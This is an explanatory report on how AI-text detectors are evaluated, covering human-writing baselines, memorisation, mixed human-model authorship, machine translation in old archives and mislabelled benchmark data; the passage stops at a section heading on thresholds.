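Detectors are less consistent at catching machine text than at recognizing human text, as *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) shows. Pangram flagged only 1 of 5,000 human-written abstracts, but the share of model-rewritten abstracts it passed as fully human varied greatly by model, reaching four in five for Muse-Glimmer.

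New models cause some of these misses, and updating the detector can fix them. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) reports that in March 2026, shortly after the release of GPT-5.4, Pangram classified 66% of that model's abstracts as fully human. After an update in May, its accuracy on GPT-5.4 rose considerably, presumably because the company had trained it on the new model's output. Pangram also correctly classified all 100 human abstracts from 2010 in the test. As supporters of a fixed stock of human writing would expect, the machine-written part of the training data went out of date within weeks, and the company could renew it without new human writing.

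Updating a detector doesn't help much if the machine text closely resembles a particular person's writing. Epoch AI showed three language models five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram missed 10% of these imitations overall and 48% of Gemini's scientific ones, although it had caught every text the models wrote from a basic prompt. These misses are a weakness of the method, but recent human text would not obviously fix them.

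Specially assembled collections of training text may soon matter less. Desai and colleagues gave general-purpose language models one text at a time and asked who had written it, without training the models as detectors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully machine-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 trusted human documents. The team still needed those documents to measure how often the models mistook human writing for machine writing.

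### The memorisation objection and the scanned books

Detectors may have low error rates on old texts because they have memorised them. Most old text that testers use is on the internet, so a detector could have trained on it, and a large classifier can memorise its training examples. In the extreme case, a detector would label anything it had seen before as human and flag everything else. It would then do very well on archives but wrongly flag every new human essay. Epoch AI's passages can't rule this out, because they come from well-known writers whose work is easy to find online. Pangram's developers describe a similar problem with public tests. In *Pangram 3.3*, Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) advise against trusting published benchmarks as a current measure, since a company can easily train on them.

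In July 2026 a blogger who runs a small online community for romance readers tried to settle the question by testing Pangram on books it could not have been trained on. *Scanning for Pangram errors* describes how the blogger bought old books on eBay after checking that neither Amazon nor the Internet Archive had a digital copy. The blogger then cut off the spines, scanned the pages, and converted the images to text with software from the AI company Mistral. The 45 books came to 2,883,616 words, which Pangram divided into 8,029 segments averaging 359 words. If Pangram relied on memorized text, it should have flagged a large share of the segments as AI-written.

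Pangram flagged four segments, labelling three AI-assisted and one AI-generated. The blogger compared the text with the page images and found that all four flags came from tables that the scanning software had invented on blank pages. In one book, *Double Duty Nurse*, the software had produced a table in Chinese. Pangram had therefore flagged the only machine-written material in the collection and none of the human prose.

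This is good evidence against memorisation of individual texts but weaker evidence for any precise error rate. At Pangram's advertised rate of one in 10,000, about 8,000 segments should produce 0.8 false flags on average, so zero flags would occur nearly half the time. Zero flags are also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.05%, or more if segments from the same book tend to be flagged or cleared together. One person chose the books, ran the test and interpreted the flags.

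The books were also old commercial fiction, which is long prose in complete sentences and suits the detector well. A model in 2026 doesn't write quite like a novelist of fifty years ago, even on the same subject, so a classifier might learn that old-fashioned prose is human. It could then label an old book human because of its style, even if it had never seen the book. Desai and colleagues tested general-purpose models for a cruder shortcut, relying on dates, by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026. For three leading models, this altered no more verdicts than running the same prompt twice, but the test left the style of the prose unchanged.

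Private essays from shortly before ChatGPT are a better test because they were written in a nearly current style and never published. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect. By 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. The programme had not run the essays through detectors, so GPTZero is unlikely to have processed them before. Pangram gave similar results. The study found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. Together with the scanned books, these essays make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the low error rates.

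The scanning errors show a risk in enlarging the stock from paper. A book printed in 1970 certainly contains no machine text, but a file made from it in 2026 might, so someone has to compare the file with the page, at least where a detector flags the text.

### What a fixed stock leaves out

Old collections cover genres unevenly. Reviews made up more than half of Emi and Spero's 28 million documents, student writing less than 0.1%, and email even less. Hard examples from one genre do help with another. Emi and Spero kept email out of training and then tested the detector on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The first classifier wrongly flagged 6.6% of them as AI-written, and mining hard examples from other genres reduced this to 0.8%. (One of their tables gives 0.00%, but their text reports that result only for a version trained on other Enron emails.) Still, 0.8% is 40 times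 the average rate they report after mining, so people who write in a genre missing from the collection can be much more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Developers can fill some gaps with more old text. Pangram 3.1 flagged 3.5% of the 12,769 poems in the company's test, compared with 0.03% of academic writing. Four months later, Pangram 3.3 flagged 0.49% of the poems in a test of the same size. Poems from before 2022 are plentiful. Languages with less text online are a harder problem, although so far the result has been missed machine text rather than false accusations. Kharisma reports that Pangram 4 misses 5.3% of machine text in Urdu, compared with 0.34% in English, while its false-positive rate stays below 0.04% in every language listed.

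A stock of human writing that ends in 2021 contains nothing about later events and no slang coined since. Mirroring can't fill this gap, because it starts from the human documents, and it may introduce a bias. A model released in 2026 can use a word in a sense that became common in 2024, which the old human texts cannot contain. If the word appears in enough mirrors, the classifier may learn to treat it as a sign of machine authorship and become more likely to flag a person who uses it today. Mirrors of old documents probably contain few such words, but the gap in time between the human texts and their mirrors widens with each new generation of models.

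Old texts also become less useful as tests once researchers publish them, because developers can then train on them, deliberately or not, and good results on them prove less. Fresh tests have to come from material that has stayed off the internet, such as the scanned books or the admissions essays. There is plenty of it, but it is slow to collect, and nobody can make more writing from before 2022.

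The biggest drawback of relying on old writing is that, even if the archives are clean, a false-positive rate measured on them may not hold for people writing in 2026. Desai and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon on 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. It flagged 0.5% of them, about 50 times its rate on the trusted documents, but the team had no independent way to establish who had written the articles. The gap is wider for scientific abstracts. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged none from 2013 to 2015 and 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025. Old writing alone can't show how many of the recent flags were mistakes.

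## The case that human and machine writing are no longer separate classes

To count a detector's mistakes, a tester has to know the correct label for each text. Some researchers argue that much recent writing has no correct label, because people and models produced it together. If they are right, the search for uncontaminated human text relies on a division that no longer matches how people write.

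Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, argue that researchers have never agreed on what detectors should detect. One definition they quote covers any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", while another covers only text that a model generates. An essay that a student wrote and a model corrected is machine text under the broad definition and probably human under the narrow one. Developers also tend to train detectors on the output of simple, direct prompts, so Geng and Poibeau think published accuracy figures apply to only part of what models can write.

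A document may also pass between a person and a model several times. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) asks whether such a document is AI-written because a model produced the first draft, or only if some of the model's words survive in the final version. A reader who has only the final version can't tell whether a model produced the first draft or whether any of its words survive.

Las Vergnas (2026), in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, imagines two researchers. One has a model construct an argument and accepts it without checking. The other develops the same argument in a long dialogue with a model, examining it critically. Both then ask the model to write up the argument and get identical wording. Nobody could distinguish the two cases from the text alone, however many categories a detector offered. Las Vergnas concludes that sorting texts by origin is "already obsolete" as a general way of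 assessing intellectual work done with AI.

In this example, though, the model wrote the final wording both times. Labelling both texts machine-written would be correct about the wording but wouldn't show who did the thinking. The example is a good reason not to use a detector's score as a measure of a student's effort, but it doesn't show that human and machine wording have merged. Las Vergnas accepts that detection may still work for other purposes. Texts worded partly by a person and partly by a model challenge the idea of a clean human baseline more directly.

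### Requests to edit

Texts that combine human and machine writing are probably common. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, which found that about two-thirds of messages about writing asked ChatGPT to modify the user's own text, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it.

That figure is a share of requests, so it doesn't measure the share of finished texts with mixed authorship. A user may ask for five revisions of one paragraph, and a critique may leave the user's wording unchanged. Still, the figure suggests that a collector who accepts any text begun by a person will accept many that a model has edited.

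Older detectors can give erratic results on edited text. Geng and Poibeau asked five models to polish or rewrite the first paragraph of Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, using four slightly different prompts. Fast-DetectGPT, a zero-shot detector, rated Turing's own paragraph 33% likely to be machine-written. The 20 edited versions scored from 19% to 79%, and ten scored lower than the original. GPT-3.5's polished version scored 27% when the prompt began "Polish" and 79% when it began "Please polish", although some of that difference may be random variation in the model's output.

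This test used only one paragraph and one detector. Turing's paragraph is also so widely reproduced that the detector's language model may have partly memorised it, which would make the original look more machine-like than most human writing.

### How EditLens scores editing

Thai and colleagues, most of whom work at Pangram, responded to the problem by replacing the two labels with a score. Their detector, EditLens, estimates how much a model has changed a text, from 0 for fully human to 1 for fully machine-written. They built it in four steps:

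1. They collected reviews, news articles, stories and educational web pages that people had written before the language models of 2022.
2. They had GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash edit these texts. The 303 editing instructions ranged from correcting grammar to "Remake all of this in a different way". The models also wrote a mirror of each human text, as in Pangram's earlier method.
3. They measured how far each new version had moved from the original.
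4. They trained a language model to predict that distance from the new version alone.

For the distance, they used a separate model that converts a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine distance, d, is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It is zero if they point in the same direction. Thai and colleagues converted it into a score as follows:

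- If d is 0.03 or less, the score is 0.
- If d is between 0.03 and 0.15, the score is (d − 0.03) / 0.12.
- If d is 0.15 or more, the score is 1.

In EditLens, an edit that moves a text by 0.09 scores 0.5. EditLens sets the scale's upper limit at the value that best separated the heaviest edits from fully generated mirrors. The lower limit came from inspecting small edits and deciding which of them left the authorship "still entirely human". Although the score is continuous, it therefore still depends on someone's judgment of where human writing ends, and a text in which a model has corrected only a few typing errors can count as human in the training data.

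They tried a second measure, based on the share of phrases in the edited text that closely match a phrase in the original. Deleting half an essay doesn't change the score on this measure, because every remaining phrase still has a match. To check both measures, they showed three experienced readers 100 pairs of edits and asked which edit in each pair showed more AI involvement. Excluding pairs that a reader judged equal, agreement between the readers and the cosine distance was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

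EditLens was right 94.0% of the time when Thai and colleagues counted any AI generation or editing as machine text. When it sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, its accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 74.7% for GPTZero. Each of five successive AI edits to a human text raised EditLens's average score. A single AI edit raised the average score of human texts by 0.38 but slightly lowered that of AI-generated texts, so the score did not simply reflect revision. When human experts edited machine text, the score fell in 89% of cases.

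These are the company's own tests, and EditLens did somewhat worse on emails and on the output of a model it hadn't trained on. Still, they show that AI editing often leaves a trace that a detector can find without seeing the original.

In a later test, Pangram ran version 3.2 of its commercial detector, which uses the same method, on 4,084 texts that were either fully human or fully machine-written, and reported false positive and false negative rates of 0.0%. After the company added 2,031 edited texts and a third label, accuracy fell to 92.0%. The two original classes remained as distinct as before in this test, and nearly all the difficulty came from the edited texts.

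Heavily edited student essays are harder still to detect. Glickenhaus and colleagues report that the share recognised as mixed authorship rose from 5.5% to 55% with Pangram 4, which still missed almost half of them.

### What a single score leaves out

Two texts can have the same score for different reasons. *MixDetect* (2026) describes a detector that estimates editing word by word and treats the overall amount as a product:

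amount of editing = share of the text affected × intensity of the changes

The overall amount of editing is 0.2 both when a model completely rewrites one-fifth of an essay (1/5 × 1) and when it changes the whole essay at one-fifth of full intensity (1 × 1/5). A teacher might forgive the light polish but object to the rewritten passage, especially if it contains the main argument. This detector's overall estimates rank texts in nearly the same order as EditLens does (correlation 0.91 to 0.94), so the word-by-word method mainly adds information about where the editing took place.

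A detector's percentage is also easy to misread as the share of words written by AI. Las Vergnas revised an article with ChatGPT and checked it with Pangram 4.1. The score rose from 10% to 23% after he accepted four suggested improvements, then fell to 17% after final typographical corrections. In another trial, unchanged sentences moved to a different category when the text around them changed. He doesn't present these trials as a measure of accuracy, but they are a good reason not to use a detector's output to label individual sentences for training data.

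On some simple measures of style, edited text does not lie partway between human and machine writing, although a scale from 0 to 1 also implies that it does. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found this by comparing about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 generated and 273,000 edited ones on 14 features, such as sentence length and punctuation. Generated text consistently differed from human text on two of them: its vocabulary was more varied, and its entropy was higher, which means that it used its words more evenly.

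Editing raised the variety of the vocabulary slightly but lowered the entropy. Generation raised both, so editing does not appear to be a weaker form of it. Editing most noticeably affected lexical density, roughly the proportion of words that carry content, which had done little to distinguish generated text. With these features, Shan and colleagues could separate edited text from generated text much better than from human text. Detectors based on neural networks were better at identifying whether a model had edited a text.

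These findings count against human and machine writing having blurred into a single continuum. Edited text looks more like a third kind of writing, or several kinds, since the traces varied with the model and the type of edit. This is a problem for anyone assembling a human baseline, because lightly edited text is the kind most likely to pass as human.

### Recording who wrote each word

In all of these experiments, researchers told a model to edit a finished human text. In *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026) recorded people writing with a model and found that they often work differently. The researchers recruited 99 people to write in English in a special text editor. In each session, which lasted about 90 minutes, participants wrote one text without AI and three with it. When using AI, they could ask a model to continue the text or revise a passage, and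 then accept or reject the result.

The editor logged every change, so the researchers know whether each token came from the person, the model or a mixture of the two, such as a human word that the model corrected. They threw out texts in which someone had pasted more than 60 characters from elsewhere. The final collection, AITDNA, contains 362 of the original 452 texts. People wrote 95 of these unaided and 267 with the model.

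On average, a model produced 51% of the tokens in a text, and the authorship switched between person and model about 23 times. The texts averaged 459 words, so there was roughly one switch every 20 words. Removing the machine-written parts of such a text would not leave a useful sample of human prose.

Dycke and colleagues point out that even a complete record of this kind doesn't settle the label. They divide the number of model tokens by the total and compare the result with a cut-off, τ:

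label = machine if (model tokens / all tokens) ≥ τ, otherwise human

A text with 30% model tokens counts as machine-written if the threshold τ is 0.1, but as human if it is 0.5. A university could plausibly use either threshold, and researchers often don't state which they chose. DetectRL, the public collection with the stock openings, includes texts that people wrote and models polished. When Dycke and colleagues reconstructed the edits, they found that some of the texts labelled machine-written contained no model tokens at all.

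The choice of τ also changes what counts as a false positive. With τ at 0.5, the false-positive rate on AITDNA was 15.5% for Pangram and 11.5% for GPTZero, far above their rates on old human writing. But Dycke and colleagues counted every verdict except "human" as a flag, so if Pangram labelled a 40% machine-written text as mixed, that was a false positive, although most people would call the verdict correct.

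Rules about the kind of AI help a writer may use are harder to enforce than rules about the amount. Dycke and colleagues tested detectors sentence by sentence. They first counted a sentence as machine text if at least half of it came from a model, and the false-positive rate was 34% for Pangram and 18% for GPTZero. They then allowed model-written sentences if the writer had asked only for help with the language. Pangram's rate rose to 60% and GPTZero's to 54%, because the detectors kept flagging sentences that the new rule permitted. Both detectors receive the text without the writer's request, and a sentence that the model polished can look much like one it invented.

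### Whether people are starting to write like models

A writer can also pick up a model's habits without using the model for a given text. Geng and Poibeau cite studies that found traces of model-favoured language in speech, essays and online text. They expect human writing to grow more like machine writing, though not identical to it, as more people read and learn from machine text.

Evidence from writing alone is ambiguous. For example, how often "delve" appears in published articles doesn't show whether an author has adopted the word or pasted it in from AI-generated text.

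Speech is better evidence than writing because a speaker can't paste in a model's text, though a lecturer can read out a script that a model wrote or edited. A word may also have been spreading before 2022 for other reasons. To rule out these explanations, a researcher would need to compare unscripted conversation from before and after ChatGPT's release, and check that the words the model overuses spread faster than similar words it doesn't overuse.

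Geng and Poibeau note that writers may change their language to avoid being flagged as AI, for instance by dropping words that readers now associate with ChatGPT.

None of this establishes that influence raises a detector's false-positive rate. Geng and Poibeau predict that human and machine text will become harder to distinguish, but they don't measure whether detectors flag influenced writers more often. A few borrowed words might barely change the score from a detector that relies on many features of a text.

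But even a small change could matter to a detector with a very strict threshold. Suppose the scores of human texts follow a bell curve, and influence moves the whole curve towards the machine end by one-fifth of a standard deviation. A threshold that used to flag 1% of human texts would then flag about 1.7%, and one that used to flag 0.01% would flag about 0.022%, more than twice as many.

In their estimates for the web, Visokay and colleagues allow for this kind of change by letting the detectors' error rates shift after the control period. Measuring the change directly would take recent texts that people are known to have written unaided. AITDNA provides 95 unaided texts, but even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 3%.

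### Why graded detectors still need human text

EditLens depends on uncontaminated human writing at least as much as a detector with two labels does. Each edited text in its training data needs a human original, because the score is the distance between the two. If a model had already edited the original, the score would reflect only the latest edits, and EditLens would learn to underestimate AI involvement. Thai and colleagues avoided this problem by using old text, so the leading tool for mixed authorship still relies on the distinction between human and machine writing that it is supposed to replace.

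A graded detector also needs human text to measure its errors, since each label has its own false-positive rate. Pangram's *Introducing AI Assistance Detection* gives these rates for human-written essays:

| Label given to a human essay | Share of essays |
|---|---|
| Fully human-written | 99.84% |
| Lightly AI-assisted | 0.14% |
| Moderately AI-assisted | 0.013% |
| Fully AI-generated | 0.0064% |

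A school that acted on any of the three AI labels would wrongly accuse about one honest student in 630. If it acted only on the "fully AI-generated" label, it would wrongly accuse about one in 15,000. Each label covers a range of the underlying score. According to Pangram's *Model Card* (2026), version 3.3 labelled scores up to 0.25 as human and scores of 0.75 or more as AI, with the two assisted labels in between. The company also needs essays of known human origin to choose these limits.

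Most institutions also don't need to define human writing, as long as their detector's baseline matches their rules on AI help. *Watermark in the Classroom* (2025) simulates this with seven kinds of AI help, from correcting spelling and grammar to writing an essay from the assignment. Essays edited in the permitted way serve as the baseline, and the detector looks for anything heavier. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) describes a detector that tries to identify separately who created a text and who edited it, which would suit a school that lets students polish their own drafts with AI but not submit AI-written ones.

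A tester can build a baseline of permitted edits by having a current model correct old human essays. This reduces the need for new writing by people who used no AI at all, a group that may be shrinking. But it still requires human originals, and correcting the spelling in a 2019 essay doesn't make it an example of current writing.

New writing would make a more representative baseline, but the collector would have to record what help each writer had, since schools' rules differ.

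## Machine text in archives and datasets labelled human

Using old writing as a human baseline assumes that people wrote nearly all of it. Detector builders often take this for granted. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) takes its human texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages recommended by Reddit users, and argues that because the collection dates from 2019, its content "was not algorithmically generated". *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) gathers more than 370,000 human texts and tries to avoid contamination by using only datasets from before November 2022.

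Not all text from before ChatGPT was written by people. Free machine translation has been online since 1997, and software was writing news reports years before ChatGPT. How much this machine text matters depends on how much of it the archives contain and whether a detector of language-model text would react to it.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) were predecessors of the models behind ChatGPT, so of all old machine text, their output is most like the text detectors are built to find today. The evidence suggests that little of that output reached the web.

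In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 500 million English web pages. Among the 0.01% of pages with the highest scores, they found text that seemed to have been machine-translated into another language and back, sites selling student essays, strings of search keywords, and adult pages with hidden paragraphs of nonsense. They thought software might have written some of the essays, though not necessarily a language model. The detector was mostly finding bad writing. In a sample of about 100 pages, its scores had a correlation of 0.74 with two readers' ratings of how badly written the pages were.

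The share of high-scoring pages jumped at the beginning of 2019, and Bahri and colleagues suggest that better text generators may be the reason. GPT-2 is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI didn't announce it until that February and held back the largest version until November.

In *Machine-Made Media*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) trained a detector for machine-written news and applied it to 15.46 million articles. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT was released, it flagged 0.88% of articles on mainstream sites and 0.39% on sites known for misinformation. They quote a false-positive rate of 1%, so errors could account for all of these flags.

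### Machine translation

The archives contain far more machine translation. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) matched sentences with their translations across 90 languages, using web pages crawled between December 2017 and February 2020. Of the 6.4 billion sentences they found with at least one translation, 57.1% existed in three or more languages. This best-known figure is easy to misread because it leaves out sentences with no translation. Sentences in eight or more languages were noticeably worse translations than those in only two, which suggests that machines had produced them.

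The 57.1% is therefore a share of translated sentences, not of the web. In the crawls, 9.4% of all English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation somewhere, and even these figures count originals along with translations. Thompson and colleagues looked up a sample of 100 heavily translated English sentences and found that most came from low-quality articles, such as tips for new boat owners, that showed no sign of having been translated into English. Publishers had apparently produced the articles in English and used software to translate them into many other languages to earn advertising revenue.

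The problem is worst in languages with little other text online, because machine translation makes up a large part of the web text in those languages. A collector who labels old web pages in such a language as human may be wrong about many of them.

English archives also contain machine text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a collection of 365 million English documents from an April 2019 crawl. Google Patents, which machine-translates foreign patents into English, contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, although applicants may have supplied their own translations of some.

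Detectors respond inconsistently to translated text. In *Tortured phrases* (2021), Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov ran a sample of French texts through the GPT-2 detector before and after machine translation into English, and the detector clearly marked the translations as fake. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), a group of detectors classified human-written texts with 96% accuracy, but accuracy fell by 20% on human-written texts that had been machine-translated into English. The main detector in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh, flagged 7.9% of machine translations from Russian, compared with about 1% of ordinary human passages. Brooks and colleagues found an Italian Wikipedia contributor who had translated 57 articles from French. Binoculars flagged all 57, while GPTZero flagged none.

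Machine translation matters more to detectors than other older kinds of machine text, because it is common and sometimes resembles a language model's output. If machine translations are labelled human in a test set, each one the detector flags counts as a false positive, and the detector looks less accurate on ordinary writing than it is. If they are labelled human in a training set, the detector learns to classify them as human. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether "human writing" includes text that a person composed and software translated.

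### Article rewriters, templates and bots

Rewriting software, such as SpinBot, replaces words with synonyms so that copied text gets past a plagiarism checker. It also replaces technical terms, and Cabanac and colleagues named the results "tortured phrases". *Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences* (2025) gives the example of "convolutional brain organization" for "convolutional neural network". By then, a program that searches for these phrases had flagged more than 18,000 scientific articles with at least five each, and publishers had retracted about 2,900.

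Rewritten text probably has little effect on detectors that measure predictability, because unusual synonyms make a text less predictable, and these detectors score less predictable text as more human. Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in human documents with synonyms. At thresholds set to flag 1% of the originals, none of the zero-shot detectors flagged more than 0.3% of the altered versions.

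The scientific archives may contain other machine text. For *Decontamination of the scientific literature* (2022), Cabanac ran 140,000 abstracts through the GPT-2 detector and found concentrations of high scores, but could not say whether translation, generation or paraphrasing had caused them.

Templates are an even simpler method. A person writes a sentence with gaps, and a program fills them with a company's earnings or an earthquake's magnitude. Hanley and Durumeric report that by 2019 Bloomberg was using a system named Cyborg to automate nearly a third of its articles. Brooks and colleagues note that the Cebuano and Swedish editions of Wikipedia contain millions of automatically generated pages.

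No language model wrote these templated sentences, and a person wrote the template, so a few of them in a baseline would hardly matter. They are a bigger problem in sources where they are concentrated. A random sample of Cebuano Wikipedia, for example, would be a poor baseline for Cebuano prose, and financial news has a similar weakness. Hanley and Durumeric found that the articles flagged on mainstream sites were largely about finance and business, the kind of news that software was already writing. Their human training examples were articles from 2018, mostly from the sites they later measured, so the training set may have included some templated text labelled human.

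### Pangram 4 on pages from 2019 to 2021

Visokay and colleagues checked older web pages more directly. Their estimates depend on a control period of 30 Common Crawl snapshots from January 2019 to December 2021, in which they count every flag as a false positive. To test that assumption, they ran Pangram 4 on 670 random pages from each snapshot, using up to 750 words of each page.

Open Pangram, the study's main detector, flagged 1,593 of the 20,100 pages (7.9%). Pangram 4 flagged 2 other pages and labelled no passage in the 1,593 as AI-written or AI-assisted.

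This is good evidence that nearly all of Open Pangram's flags on old pages are errors. It also suggests that text resembling modern model output appeared on at most about one page in 2,000, even after allowing for chance and for the machine text that Pangram 4 misses on benchmarks.

However, Pangram 4 is not fully independent evidence. It tends to miss the same machine texts as Open Pangram, and it was trained on old text the company had labelled human. If that text included GPT-2 output or machine translations, the detector learned to classify them as human. The hard-negative mining that Emi and Spero described would make this worse, because any GPT-2 text in the human pool would have been among the most likely to be picked for retraining. This training is partly designed to produce a low flag rate on old pages.

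Another of Visokay and colleagues' results avoids this difficulty, because it involves Binoculars, which does not learn from labelled texts. Among 1.77 million English pages from the control period, it and Open Pangram both flagged 5,278. If their flags were unrelated, they would be expected to agree on 5,422 by chance. Real machine text would raise the number, because both detectors tend to catch it. Suppose one page in a thousand, or 1,770 pages, had been machine-written. Each detector catches about 72% of the machine text in RAID, so both should have flagged about 930 of those pages on top of the chance overlap:

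1,770 × 0.72 × 0.727 ≈ 930

The overlap showed no such excess. Visokay and colleagues report it to show that the two detectors make unrelated errors on human text, but it is also evidence against a hidden stock of language-model text. That evidence is weaker for text from the oldest models, because Binoculars did worse than chance on some output from MPT. Binoculars also seems less sensitive on real web pages than on benchmarks.

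Both checks stop at December 2021. Companies were selling writing tools based on GPT-3 by then, so the evidence supports a cut-off at the end of 2021 better than one at ChatGPT's release eleven months later.

### How dates mislead

A clean period is useful only if a collector can tell which texts were written in it, but only 10% to 15% of the web pages sampled by Pew Research Center had a date.

If a page has a date, the publisher supplied it and can backdate it to make a new site look established. Nothing in the page would reveal this. Even an accurate date can mislead, because it usually records when the page first appeared. A 2018 guide that someone rewrote with ChatGPT in 2024 may still be dated 2018.

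*C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, relied on dates of this kind. It started with about a million answers from the question-and-answer site Zhihu, many of them recent, and kept the 25,833 created before 2020. This cautious cut-off probably removed nearly all the model-generated text. But a creation time would not show whether an author had later edited the answer, and the copies were made after the recent answers had appeared, so they may include such edits.

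A crawl date is better evidence than the date a page displays, because the archive sets it, not the publisher. The text must have been written by then, so a copy that Common Crawl made in April 2019 cannot contain anything from ChatGPT. A copy from 2025 is almost no help in dating the text, which could be a week or twenty years old.

Some researchers try to date a page by its first appearance in the Internet Archive. Dodge and colleagues did this for C4 and found that the Archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses, sometimes many months after the page appeared. The date also applies only to the first archived copy, so if the page has changed since then, its current text may be newer.

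The safest source of old text is a copy that an independent archive made at the time, such as a Wikipedia download from April 2022, rather than the current version of a page that carries an old date. A cryptographic timestamp can make a date harder to forge, but few old texts have one. Even a proven date rules out only models built later, so a page from 2019 may still be a machine translation.

### Wrong labels in DetectRL

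Text can be correctly dated and still be mislabelled when researchers turn it into a dataset. Shill and Nandi found such a fault in DetectRL. Each of its source records holds a human document, a machine document and several altered versions of both, and it also comes with ready-made training and test sets. In one test set, 336 of the 1,008 records labelled human contain machine text, as do 10,847 of 32,574 in the corresponding training set, almost exactly a third in each case.

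Shill and Nandi confirmed the fault by matching the affected records to the source collection. They also compared character trigrams, which are overlapping sequences of three characters. Two versions of the same document share most of their trigrams, even if someone has changed a few words, while two different documents share far fewer. The source fields held what their names promised, so the mistake must have happened when the creators assembled the sets. (Shill and Nandi's main text describes the error as human text labelled machine, but the appendix that gives these counts describes the reverse.)

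They found the problem only in those sets and used the source records for their own tests. A share so close to one-third suggests a programming error that misplaced a whole category of text. Someone with the usual worries about contamination would not have looked for it, because the human documents themselves were sound.

### Shortcuts in the machine half

Faults in the machine half of a dataset can also lead a detector to misjudge human writing. Dingfelder and Riess searched the 56,000 machine texts in DetectRL for phrases left over from the exchange with the model, including stock openings and refusals to do the task, and 20,325 of the texts matched.

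| Model | Stock openings | Refusals | Other leftovers | Share of the model's texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-instant | 13,261 | 448 | 87 | 98.5% |
| Google PaLM | 1,585 | 1,703 | 964 | 30% |
| Llama 2 | 1,352 | 27 | 611 | 14% |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 6 | 273 | 2% |

The search was approximate, and some matches in the last group, such as the word "article", are probably false positives. But the phrases were so common in Claude-instant's texts that a classifier could do very well by learning little else.

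Dingfelder and Riess tested how far a RoBERTa classifier relied on this shortcut. It was 99.9% accurate on ordinary test data, but when they used superficial wording to exploit the shortcut, it misclassified 492 of 560 human texts as machine-written. After they cleaned the training data, the same test produced 16 errors.

However, the leftover phrases made no real difference to accuracy when classifiers trained on scientific abstracts were tested on other kinds of writing. The classifiers had evidently learned more general features as well.

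Removing such phrases doesn't make the two halves comparable, because they usually come from different places. For *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) assembled 1,882 Russian documents, with human texts from archives older than 2022 and machine texts from four model families. A classifier given only the name of each document's source typically separated the classes perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. A real detector isn't given that name, but its input carries traces of the source in formatting, length and subject. In one test, a cleaning step that left every character of the text unchanged but altered which lines the software treated as headings turned a confident machine verdict into a human one.

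The Kazakh study shows a similar effect on people's writing. In its test data, 86% of human passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of machine passages. The detector flagged 2.4% of human passages without digits and 0.6% of those with them. The higher figure is based on only about five flags, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Benchmarks with newer human text

DetectRL is unlikely to be the only flawed collection. *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (2024) tested datasets from competitions and research papers by measuring the texts' structural features, their robustness to deliberate alterations, and how well common detectors performed on them. Every dataset failed at least one test. But these tests only measure properties of the texts, so they can't establish who wrote the ones labelled human.

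That gap matters most for human text collected after 2022. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), for example, takes its human product reviews from an Amazon collection published after ChatGPT's release. It lists seven cleaning steps, such as removing duplicates and web addresses, but none that filters reviews by date. Some of the reviews may therefore be machine-written, though probably not many if most were written before that release.

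No one appears to have published an audit of the recent texts labelled human in such benchmarks. DetectRL's creators had kept the original human and machine documents side by side, so Shill and Nandi could prove that its labels were wrong. Someone checking a review from 2023 has no such original to compare it with.

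## What mislabelled text does to training, thresholds and reported error rates

Without such audits, nobody knows how much machine text the human half of a recent benchmark contains, but it is possible to calculate what a given amount would do. The effect depends on how the baseline is used. Setting a detector's threshold on contaminated text makes the detector too lenient, while counting errors on that text makes a good detector look unreliable.

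As before, ε is the share of the human baseline that is really machine text. FPR is the detector's false-positive rate, TPR is its sensitivity to machine texts like those hidden in the baseline, and m is the share of the whole baseline that the detector flags.

The flagged texts are a mixture of human texts flagged by mistake and machine texts flagged correctly:

m = (1 − ε) × FPR + ε × TPR

For example, if ε is 5%, a baseline of 1,000 texts contains 950 human texts and 50 machine texts. A detector that flags 1% of human texts and 80% of machine texts will flag about 10 human texts and 40 machine texts, or 50 of the 1,000, so m is about 5%.

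### Thresholds

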